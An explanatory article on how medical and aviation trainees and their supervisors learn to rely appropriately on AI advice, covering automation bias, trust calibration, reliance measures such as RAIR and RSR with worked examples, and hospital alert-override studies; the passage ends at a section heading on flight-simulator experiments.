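# Appropriate reliance on AI in high-stakes training: how trainees and supervisors learn when to trust it

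## What appropriate reliance means and why training makes it harder

Appropriate reliance on an automated adviser means recognizing which of its advice is correct and following only that. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, began studying this problem as automation spread through cockpits, ships and industrial plants. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI) that reads medical scans or suggests diagnoses. Many people who use these systems are still in training. A junior doctor or student pilot has to learn the job while also learning when to trust a machine's advice about it.

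In a hypothetical case, a resident, a qualified doctor training in a specialty, sees a patient with sudden severe chest pain. She types the symptoms into a large language model (LLM), an AI system such as ChatGPT that answers in written language. The LLM diagnoses a heart attack and recommends starting a blood thinner. But she has left out that the patient's blood pressure is much lower in one arm than in the other. That difference points to a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, and a blood thinner can kill a patient with such a tear. A senior doctor will review the case and sign off on the diagnosis later in the shift.

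An AI's wording may not warn a trainee that its answer is wrong. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI* reports that LLMs typically phrase their output as a definite recommendation, without showing the reader how uncertain the model is. In *Preparing tomorrow’s physicians for AI-driven healthcare*, an anaesthesia resident describes AI giving its answers "in a very professional way" even when the knowledge behind them is wrong.

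### Trust, reliance and the errors that follow

If the resident gives the blood thinner, she has relied on the LLM. Reliance is behaviour that an observer could record, whereas trust is an attitude. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow.

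People often cannot rely on a system they trust. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people also rely on systems they do not much trust. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment software could predict a defendant's behaviour. They preferred to use it anyway because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions, a preference that a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed.

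Following the LLM's wrong diagnosis is over-reliance. If the LLM had suggested a torn aorta and the resident had dismissed the idea, that would have been under-reliance. Her mistake with the blood thinner is also a commission error, which means acting on a wrong recommendation that other available information contradicts, in this case the two blood pressures. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the hospital's prescribing software might fail to flag a dangerous pair of drugs, and the resident might order both without reading the medication list.

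Automation bias is the habit behind both kinds of error. Mosier and colleagues defined it in 1998 as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. Jovchevski and colleagues treat this definition as the standard one. Complacency overlaps with automation bias but concerns only checking. A complacent person checks a system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. A resident can be complacent for months without harming anyone, because a missed check matters only when the system fails.

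### Misuse, disuse and trust that fits the system

The older vocabulary comes from aviation and process control. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley defined "use" as an operator voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers.

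False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rarely the event they want to detect occurs. Suppose one patient in a hundred has a condition, and an alarm catches nine in ten of those patients but also goes off for one in ten of the healthy ones. Among 1,000 patients, it will give 9 true alarms and 99 false ones. With eleven false alarms for every true one, staff have some reason to ignore it. When designers and managers automate a function without regard for the people who must work with it, Parasuraman and Riley call this "abuse", and they argue that it encourages both misuse and disuse.

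Lee and See tie misuse and disuse to how well trust matches a system's real capability. Trusting a system more than its capability warrants invites misuse, and trusting it less invites disuse. When trust and capability match, trust is calibrated. Lee and See also describe two finer properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is good when large differences in capability produce equally large differences in trust. Specificity is high when trust attaches to a particular function of the system, or to its state at a particular moment, and low when a person trusts or distrusts the system as a whole. For example, an LLM may do better on stomach and bowel disease than on neurological complaints. A resident who trusts it equally on both could have the right amount of trust on average but trust it too little on the first and too much on the second.

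A trusting disposition does not seem to cause inappropriate reliance. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, people used an automated system whose reliability stayed constant. Those who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but say this idea needs testing.

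According to Lee and See, calibrated trust rests on performance (what the system does and how well it has done it), process (how it works and whether its method suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it and whether they intended the present use). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. A trainee usually knows something about the system's performance from a few weeks of cases, but much less about its process or purpose.

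### Three proposed causes of automation bias

Researchers have proposed that people follow wrong automated advice because they want to save effort, see the machine as an authority, or feel less responsible for the result.

The effort explanation for automation bias is that people are "cognitive misers", who put as little thought into a decision as they can. Skitka and colleagues argued in 2000 that the bias comes mainly from this tendency and only weakly from beliefs about computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also calls the preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor of the bias.

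Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues that supports the authority explanation. Most participants expected an automated aid to perform much better than a human one. Participants who heard why the aid might err came to trust it more, even though the researchers had told them that it made twice as many errors as the participants did.

These two explanations may hold under different conditions. In earlier work by Skitka's group, belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted compliance when the contradicting information was easy to see, but attention and effort mattered far more when people had to look for it. A resident who follows the LLM despite having both blood pressures on the screen is more likely to be deferring to its authority, while saving effort is the more likely reason if nobody has measured the second arm.

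Diffused responsibility is an idea from the study of groups, where people often work less hard at a task they share. A person who treats the machine as a colleague may leave part of the checking to it. In hospitals, people also share the checking with each other, so the resident may expect the senior doctor to catch a mistake, and the senior doctor may assume that the resident has already looked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with accountability. That fits this explanation, but it fits the effort explanation about as well, since people who must answer for a result have a reason to work harder at it.

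### Why training is a special case

An experienced cardiologist can check the LLM's answer against what she knows, but a trainee may have nothing to check it against. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that people can verify an AI's recommendation only if they know enough about the task to recognise a correct solution. Someone checking a highlighted route through a maze has to know what counts as a valid path, and the resident in the chest pain case has to know what unequal blood pressures mean.

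A trainee learns by working through cases of chest pain, including some she handles badly. An LLM can now do much of this work for her, and the better it is, the less reason she has on any given night to do it herself. Writing a clinical note also helps a doctor organise her thoughts and find gaps in her knowledge, according to *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education*, and heavy use of AI-written notes may weaken those skills. The doctors interviewed in *Resident Physicians’ Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Implications for Medical Education* worried that routine use of AI would erode their clinical reasoning, which they would need most when the AI was unavailable or disagreed with them. Neither paper measured a loss of skill.

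*From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* is more hopeful and presents each AI suggestion as a small lesson, because the clinician has to review it and then confirm or override it. That seems right for a trainee who has already formed an opinion about the patient, but one who hasn't can confirm the suggestion while having little to check it against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* accordingly recommends that residents build independent diagnostic skill while they learn to use AI.

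Trainees also have trouble learning how reliable the system is. An expert can often see at once whether its advice is sensible, so every case gives her a little evidence. A trainee may have to wait for a test result or a senior colleague's correction, and in many cases gets neither. Experiments on AI advice rarely capture this difficulty. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, but a novice who spends an hour on a laboratory task, unlike a trainee, is not trying to become good at it.

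The supervisor, by contrast, has to decide how far to trust the trainee. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* describes medical training as a system of graduated responsibility, in which learners observe, then perform tasks under direct supervision, then under looser supervision, and finally practise alone. At each step, a senior doctor decides how far to trust the trainee with a particular kind of case. Lee and See's definition of trust covers people as well as machines, so it applies here too, and the supervisor's trust can be badly calibrated in the same ways.

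Before AI, a correct diagnosis in the notes was reasonable evidence that the resident could make that diagnosis. Now the same note could come from a resident who worked it out, one who copied the LLM's answer, or one who caught the LLM's error. An incorrect note is just as hard to interpret, since the resident may have accepted bad advice, overruled good advice or made the same mistake as the LLM. Each case calls for different teaching, but a supervisor who sees only the finished note cannot tell which one occurred, and may not know that the resident used AI. Physicians in the focus groups of *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* said that students and residents use OpenEvidence, an AI tool for medical questions, and similar systems whether or not anyone tells them to. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* adds that educators may not be familiar with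 the tools their learners use.

### When following the machine counts as a bias

If the LLM is right more often than the resident, it seems odd to accuse her of bias for following it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the philosophical case for "AI preemptionism", the view that a reliable AI's verdict should replace the user's own reasons. The argument is that if an adviser regularly outperforms you, mixing your own judgement into its answer will on average make the answer worse.

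Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, they should follow the AI. But if the AI then turns out to be wrong, the decision counts as a failure under the usual definition of appropriate reliance. Fok and Weld call this grading by outcome. They prefer to grade the strategy, so that reliance is appropriate when the AI was *expected* to do better than the person. Most experiments still grade by outcome, since the researchers know the right answers in advance. This is informative over many cases, because someone who keeps accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice must be able to tell them apart to some extent, but a single bad outcome shows very little.

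Lange rejects preemptionism for three reasons. An AI may lack a fact that the user has, it shows no hesitation that might alert the user, and a doctor who drops her own reasons for an unexplained verdict is left with none. He argues that users should instead add the AI's output to their other evidence. In practice, they should defer to the AI unless the question is outside the domain where the system has proved reliable, there are signs of systematic error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider. The last exception applies to the resident, who never typed in the blood pressures. So even a high opinion of the LLM does not excuse her, provided she understood what the finding meant.

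Jovchevski and colleagues include a similar condition in their concept of automation bias. They require that the contradicting evidence was accessible, meaning that someone with the expertise appropriate to the role could have recognised it with proper effort. Evidence does not count if workload or poor design made it unreasonably hard for the operator to reach. They call the bias weak when the person never looks at the evidence, which they liken to negligence, and strong when the person looks at it and follows the machine anyway.

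The strong form is the disputed one, because it can look like a sensible response to doubt about one's own judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues rely partly on a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI answer that contradicted their own. Switching improved the estimate 29 times and overturned a correct one 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as automation bias, but the experts may have had the same grounds for switching in all 67 cases. Labelling only the harmful switches as bias means judging them by their outcomes, and a split of 38 to 29 is too close to even to show that switching was a poor policy.

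They answer the objection that deference can be rational by imagining a loan officer who accepts an AI's high-risk score for an applicant with irregular earnings, despite knowing that the system's data contained too few such people. The example is convincing mainly because the officer has a specific reason to doubt this score. A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues gives firmer support. Participants saw a stranger's record and then decided whether to cooperate with the stranger. Among those who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated in the control group, compared with 44% when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as AI-generated. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

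Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to make the standard exact. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and they measure how often a person follows the AI separately from how well the person judges when to follow it. Suppose two residents each disagree with an AI on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 80 of them. Both residents follow the AI 80 times. The first follows it exactly when it is right and gets all 100 questions correct. The second chooses at random when to follow it and gets about 68 correct, fewer than the 80 she would have got by always following it. Her problem is that she cannot tell the AI's good advice from its bad, not that she follows it too often, so a warning against over-reliance would not help her.

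Judging complacency also requires a standard, because we can't tell whether a person checks too little without knowing how much checking would be best. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* worked out an optimal checking strategy for a flight simulation and applied it to data from earlier experiments. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time, which does not fit the complacency explanation. The best amount of checking also depends on the decision. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) lists four factors that may determine whether to rely on an LLM directly or check further: the stakes, whether the decision is reversible, the effort of verification, and access to outside expertise. All four are reasons for the resident to check, because the drug could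 kill, its effects are hard to undo, a second look at the blood pressures takes a minute, and a senior doctor is available.

To call her error automation bias, a supervisor would have to show that the contrary evidence was available to her, that she had time to use it, and that she repeatedly ignores such evidence. The supervisor would also have to show that a doctor at her stage should have understood the evidence, which is the hardest part to establish with a trainee. If nobody has yet taught her what unequal blood pressures mean, she lacks knowledge of the aorta, and telling her to be more sceptical of the LLM will not teach her that.

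## How reliance and trust are measured

A single case cannot show whether a resident habitually ignores evidence against an AI's advice. Someone has to observe her over many cases and count what she does, and a poorly chosen measure can hide the habit.

### Counting how often people follow advice

The simplest measure is the acceptance rate, the share of AI recommendations that a person follows. Some researchers call it the agreement fraction. The override rate is the remaining share, which the person rejects or changes. A resident who follows 87 of 100 recommendations has an acceptance rate of 87% and an override rate of 13%.

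Both rates include cases where the resident and the AI agreed from the start, and in those cases the advice may have made no difference. The switch fraction excludes them by measuring only the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the AI's answer.

When the answer is a number, a person can also move part of the way. Weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

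Suppose a resident estimates that a patient has lost 400 ml of blood, the AI estimates 800 ml, and she settles on 700 ml. She has moved 300 ml of the 400 ml between her first estimate and the AI's, so her weight of advice is 300 ÷ 400, or 0.75. A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely. The measure is undefined when her first estimate matches the AI's. Raees and Papangelis invert the fraction in their appendix, which would turn 0.75 into 1.33, so readers may want to check which version a study used.

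None of these measures depends on whether the advice was right, so a resident can raise her acceptance rate by following bad advice. Final accuracy does, and 16 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported it. But accuracy combines the resident's skill, the AI's skill and how well she used the advice.

Splitting the cases by whether the AI was right gives two more useful figures. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the person accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that the person rejects. An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why the overall share of appropriate decisions is not enough. Adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised that share by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations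 and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. They seem simply to have followed the AI somewhat more often, which raises the overall share whenever most of its advice is right.

### Three ways of classifying a decision

Even an over-reliance rate can be misleading. If an AI misses a fracture on an X-ray and the resident also reports no fracture, she may have abandoned a correct answer because of the AI, or she may have missed the fracture herself. To tell which, a researcher needs to know what she would have answered without seeing the AI's answer.

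A person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Across 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis found three ways of classifying these combinations. Ten studies used the traditional view, ten used the "appropriateness" view from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), and two used the "dominance" view that Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023.

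| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
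| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view uses only the advice and the final answer, so it counts both versions of the missed fracture as over-reliance. The appropriateness view separates them and excludes the four combinations in which the person and the AI agreed at first. Schemmer and colleagues argue that when all three answers match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. If she abandons an answer that the AI shared, it is doubtful that the result reflects reliance at all.

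The dominance view names all eight combinations because it focuses on how strongly the technology influences the person and whether that influence helps or harms. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" means correcting a mistake by taking good advice, which is a success under the other two views.

### Two trainees with the same acceptance rate

The appropriateness view produces two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

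RAIR = wrong first answers that the person changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = right first answers that the person kept against the AI's wrong answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Suppose two trainees each read the same 100 wrist X-rays and decide whether there is a fracture. For each X-ray, they write down a first answer, see the AI's answer and then give a final one. The AI is right on 80 X-rays. Each trainee's first answers are right on 56 of those 80 and wrong on the other 24. On the 20 X-rays that the AI gets wrong, each trainee's first answers are right on 14 and make the same mistake as the AI on 6. So each trainee would score 70% alone, compared with 80% for the AI.

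The trainees disagree with the AI on 38 X-rays, including 24 where it could help them and 14 where it could mislead them. Trainee A switches to the AI's answer in 18 of the 24 and keeps their own answer in 7 of the 14. Trainee B switches in all 24 and keeps their own answer in 13 of the 14. Neither trainee changes an answer when the AI agrees with it.

| Measure | Trainee A | Trainee B |
|---|---|---|
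| Acceptance rate | 87% | 87% |
| Override rate | 13% | 13% |
| Switch fraction | 25 of 38 (66%) | 25 of 38 (66%) |
| Over-reliance rate | 13 of 20 (65%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Under-reliance rate | 6 of 80 (7.5%) | 0 of 80 (0%) |
| RAIR | 18 of 24 (0.75) | 24 of 24 (1.00) |
| RSR | 7 of 14 (0.50) | 13 of 14 (0.93) |
| Final accuracy | 81% | 93% |

A supervisor who saw only the acceptance and override rates could not tell these trainees apart. But Trainee A would have scored 80% by accepting all the AI's advice, so deliberating helped her read only one more X-ray correctly, while it helped Trainee B read 13 more.

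Trainee B's over-reliance rate of 35% still looks worrying, but in six of her seven errors, she had misread the X-ray before she saw the AI's answer. She changed a right answer to match the AI's wrong one only once. The other six errors call for more teaching about wrist fractures.

Studies can also use the same name for different calculations. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance in their appendix as the number of right first answers changed to wrong ones, divided by the number of initial disagreements. By that definition, Trainee A's rate is 18% instead of 65%, although her decisions are the same.

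*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate the range of accuracy possible at a given acceptance rate in yes-or-no tasks. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and a trainee accepts 87 of its recommendations. She must accept at least 7 wrong ones, so her accuracy can be at most 93%. If all 13 of her overrides fall on right recommendations, it drops to 67%. When the AI is right 70% of the time and the trainee accepts 70% of its advice, the range is 40% to 100%. The same formula shows that with an AI that is right 80% of the time, a trainee who accepts less than 60% of its advice will do worse than the AI, even if she rejects every wrong recommendation.

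The dominance view replaces RAIR and RSR with ratios of odds. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, give the formulas, in which N is the total number of cases:

automation bias = [misled ÷ (N − misled)] ÷ [held firm ÷ (N − held firm)]

detrimental algorithmic aversion = [stayed wrong ÷ (N − stayed wrong)] ÷ [corrected ÷ (N − corrected)]

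In "misled" and "held firm" cases, the person's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong. In "stayed wrong" and "corrected" cases, the first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. An automation-bias ratio above 1 means that people gave up right answers after wrong advice more often than they kept them. Trainee A's ratio is 1, because she was misled 7 times and held firm 7 times, and Trainee B's is 0.07. Trainee A's aversion ratio is 0.29 and Trainee B's is 0, where lower is better.

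RAIR and RSR have to be read together, because someone who never changes her answer has an RSR of 100% and a RAIR of 0%, while someone who always adopts the AI's answer has the reverse. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists each classify 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant before and after seeing an AI's advice. The dermatologists were close to the first case. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases, an RSR of 86%. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases, a RAIR of 10%, so teaching them to be more suspicious of AI would have been a mistake. Overall, the advice led them to correct 139 answers and spoil 82, a net gain of 57 in 5,352 classifications, which agrees with the 1%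 rise in accuracy that the paper reports.

The ideal level of each measure depends on the kind of errors the AI makes. Schemmer and colleagues point out that people can learn to spot systematic errors, such as a kind of fracture that the AI tends to miss, but not random ones. If all of an AI's errors were random and it was better than the trainee on average, her best policy would be to always follow it, and her RSR would be 0. Schemmer and colleagues therefore set no target for either measure. They call reliance appropriate when the person with advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Trainee A passes that test by a single X-ray, which suggests that the test is better as a minimum than as a goal.

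### Why the first answer matters, and how recording it can change the result

A researcher needs a person's first answer to calculate RAIR or RSR. Trainee A ended with the right answer on 74 of the X-rays that the AI read correctly. She already had it on 56 of them and took it from the AI on 18, but her final answers alone don't show the difference. That is why 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis had people decide, see the advice and then decide again.

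Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, used this design in a trivia tournament between teams of experienced players. On some questions, the human players agreed on a guess, then saw the guesses of two AI teammates, with explanations and confidence scores, before giving a final answer. People who get a second look at a question may change their minds without any advice, so recording the first guess does not quite isolate the AI's effect, although Gor and colleagues call it essential for doing so. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, allowed for this by including a group of students who answered each question twice with no AI in between.

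Writing down an answer may also make people reluctant to change it. Schoeffer and colleagues give this anchoring effect as one reason for studying decisions where the advice appears at once, along with the fact that people at work often see an AI's output before forming their own view. If anchoring occurs, a test that requires a first answer will tend to give a trainee a lower RAIR and a higher RSR than they would have on the ward.

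The evidence for such an effect is mixed. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction together with the question, and others made their own prediction first. Guo and colleagues, who later reanalysed the data, report that the original study found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy or error rates. Reliance could still have differed, because following more good advice and more bad advice can leave accuracy unchanged.

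Other results show that people are more reluctant to change some first answers than others. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzes 206 disagreements between 27 participants and an AI. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's, even after the analysis controlled for whether each answer was right. In the trivia tournament, when one AI teammate repeated a team's wrong guess, the team failed to benefit from correct AI advice 64.5% of the time. But everyone in these two studies had recorded a first answer, so neither shows what people would have done without one.

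Researchers can instead estimate a person's first answer without asking for it. In 2022, Tejeda and colleagues built a statistical model to infer how people rely on an AI when they see its advice immediately, and checked the model's predictions in an experiment on classifying everyday images. Researchers can also study how a person reaches a decision, by recording which information the person checked or by stopping the task to ask what is going on.

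### Separating too much reliance from poor discrimination

RAIR and RSR show where a trainee went wrong, but not how much each kind of error lowered her performance or how much better she could have done. The decision-theoretic framework of Guo and colleagues addresses both. Its ideal decision-maker chooses, case by case, between the person's first answer and the AI's.

For the two trainees, the baseline is 80, the higher of the scores from always following the AI and always keeping the first answer. The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score, which can be at most 94 because both available answers are wrong on six X-rays. Combining the trainee's judgement with the AI's can therefore improve on the baseline by at most 14.

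The next step is to ask how well the ideal decision-maker would do if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the trainee did. Both trainees followed it in 25 of their 38 disagreements. The ideal decision-maker would pick the 24 where the AI was right and be forced to accept one where it was wrong, for a score of 93. This splits the shortfall in two:

reliance loss = (94 − 93) ÷ 14 = 7% for both trainees

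discrimination loss = (93 − 81) ÷ 14 = 86% for Trainee A, and (93 − 93) ÷ 14 = 0% for Trainee B

Trainee A follows the AI only one more time than she ideally should, but often on the wrong X-rays. She scored 81, and would have scored about 77 on average by picking her 25 switches at random, so she showed only a limited ability to tell when the AI is right. Practice with the kind of X-rays that the AI misreads would probably help her.

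The figure of 94 assumes that the X-rays contain enough information to reveal every error the AI makes. Guo and colleagues call such an estimate an upper bound, because it treats the right choice in each case as knowable. They also describe a lower bound, which groups similar cases and uses the best single choice for each group. The framework can also weight some errors more heavily than others. In the emergency department, missing a torn aorta could count far more than ordering an unnecessary scan, and a trainee who often overrides an AI that rules out tears might then have the better score.

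Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments and reached conclusions that the original measures had not revealed. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their judgement, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with questions from a law school admission test, people with AI advice did better than either the AI or people working alone. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made participants over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the gap between their performance and the ideal came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

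Fogliato and colleagues found that the form of the answer also matters. Participants did better when they gave the probability that a defendant would be re-arrested than when they answered yes or no. A test in which a trainee gives only a final diagnosis may therefore understate what she knows.

### Asking people how much they trust the AI

A questionnaire is easier to run than any of these tests. The best known is the 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system," express distrust. The other seven, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is reliable," express trust or familiarity. Researchers often reverse-score the distrust items and average all 12.

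That average treats distrust as the opposite of trust. Jian and colleagues found support for this, but when Spain and colleagues tested the scale in 2008, the items fell into two separate groups. A resident might be both confident in an LLM and wary of it, and her average would be close to that of someone with no opinion.

Twelve items are also too many to ask after every case. In 2025, McGrath and colleagues published a three-item version of the scale, which predicted people's *intentions* to rely on an AI about as well as the full scale did. Schemmer and colleagues used four items adapted from other sources, including "The AI can be trusted to provide reliable support."

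Researchers usually report that such items are internally consistent, meaning that people who agree with one tend to agree with the others. Schemmer and colleagues obtained a Cronbach's alpha, the standard index of consistency, of 0.89 out of 1. But a consistent questionnaire can still be a poor guide to behaviour. In their experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and half of them saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. Average trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.45 without the highlights and 4.40 with them. RAIR was 30% without the highlights and 39% with them, while RSR hardly differed. The difference in RAIR was only just statistically significant, but if it was real, the trust scores did not reflect it.

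Questionnaire answers partly predict behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who said they relied more on an AI tended to follow its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so self-reports explained only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. A supervisor who uses a questionnaire to judge one trainee's reliance therefore faces a large margin of error.

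*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested whether trust ratings track the quality of individual recommendations. The pilot study recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through an online panel. Each participant read 21 short, fictional cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from an LLM. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, then rated how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. They learned whether it was right only after rating it.

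On average, participants rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than right ones on the seven-point trust scale, but still accepted half of them (374 of 748). They accepted 84% of the right ones, so they were not simply guessing. The mismatch between trust and acceptance is more striking because one of the three trust questions was directly about acting on the advice.

A trust rating can fall without changing a decision. If a nurse accepts any recommendation that she rates above 4, a drop from 5.0 to 4.2 lowers her trust score but does not change the patient's care. The pilot does not show whether this happened. The difference in trust is an average over many people and cases, and Choudhury and colleagues caution that it does not show that individuals recognised an error before accepting it.

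The design also limits the behavioural result. Participants gave no answer before seeing the AI's advice, so some of the 374 acceptances may be mistakes they would have made without it. One group had 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted its 50 missing decisions as rejections. Excluding these raises acceptance of wrong advice slightly, to 52%, and lowers rejection of right advice from 16% to 13%. The AI was also wrong more than half the time, an error rate few hospitals would accept.

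People may misjudge how much they relied on an AI. Ren had 342 students answer reasoning questions, some with help from ChatGPT, and compared the students' estimates of how much they had relied on it with their chat logs. On an index where higher values mean a closer match, students who used ChatGPT freely scored 0.41, and those who completed a short reflection exercise before their final answer scored 0.59. Students who used ChatGPT without the exercise accepted 62.4% of its wrong answers. A trainee who sincerely reports that she only uses the LLM to check her own ideas could therefore be mistaken.

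### What override records in hospitals show

Hospitals already have large records of people rejecting automated advice. When a doctor orders a drug that could harm the patient, the prescribing software shows an alert. The doctor then changes the order or overrides the alert, often giving a reason, and the software records the choice. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

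An override rate does not show whether the clinicians were wrong, because many alerts are irrelevant to the patient. To find out, researchers have had experts review the patients' charts. In a 2014 study of outpatient prescribing by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode just over half of about 157,000 alerts, and reviewers judged roughly half of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. That share varied widely by type of alert. Clinicians overrode alerts about kidney function and allergies at nearly the same rate (78% and 77%), but reviewers found 12% of the kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides.

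In a 2018 study, Wong and colleagues reviewed 2,448 overridden alerts in intensive care units and judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. Inappropriate overrides led to 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 alerts, compared with 2.7 for appropriate ones. This difference supports the reviewers' judgements and suggests that chart review can identify the overrides more likely to lead to harm.

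These studies examine only the alerts that clinicians rejected, so they can reveal under-reliance but not cases where a doctor cancelled a sound prescription because of a mistaken alert. Measuring those cases would require reviewers to judge accepted alerts as well. Alert logs also leave out dangerous orders that triggered no warning, so they don't capture omission errors.

One advantage of drug alerts as a source of data is that the doctor enters the order before the alert appears, so the record contains something close to a first answer. If reviewers judged both the original order and the alert, a hospital could estimate RAIR and RSR from ordinary work. When an AI gives its diagnosis before the resident has written anything, the record contains no first answer.

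An accepted recommendation may not have influenced the decision. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians thought aloud while making treatment decisions with an AI's recommendations in front of them. The AI never meaningfully affected the choices of seven clinicians, who made 21 decisions in all. A log would still have recorded an acceptance whenever their decision happened to match the recommendation. It would also have missed the AI's effect on one clinician, who kept to the original plan but said the AI had prompted more thought about drugs to raise the patient's blood pressure.

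Records of LLM use are even harder to interpret, because a resident can take two of the model's suggestions, reword a third and ignore the rest. Ren handled this by treating the last explicit answer in each chat as the AI's advice. That works for questions with a fixed set of answers, but a treatment plan rarely consists of a single answer.

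## Flight-simulator experiments: following a wrong aid and missing what it missed

Hospital records rarely show what a doctor would have done without the AI, but an experimenter can find out by withholding the aid from half the participants. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on a research programme for NASA, describes such an experiment with 80 students.

### What the aid gave and what it cost

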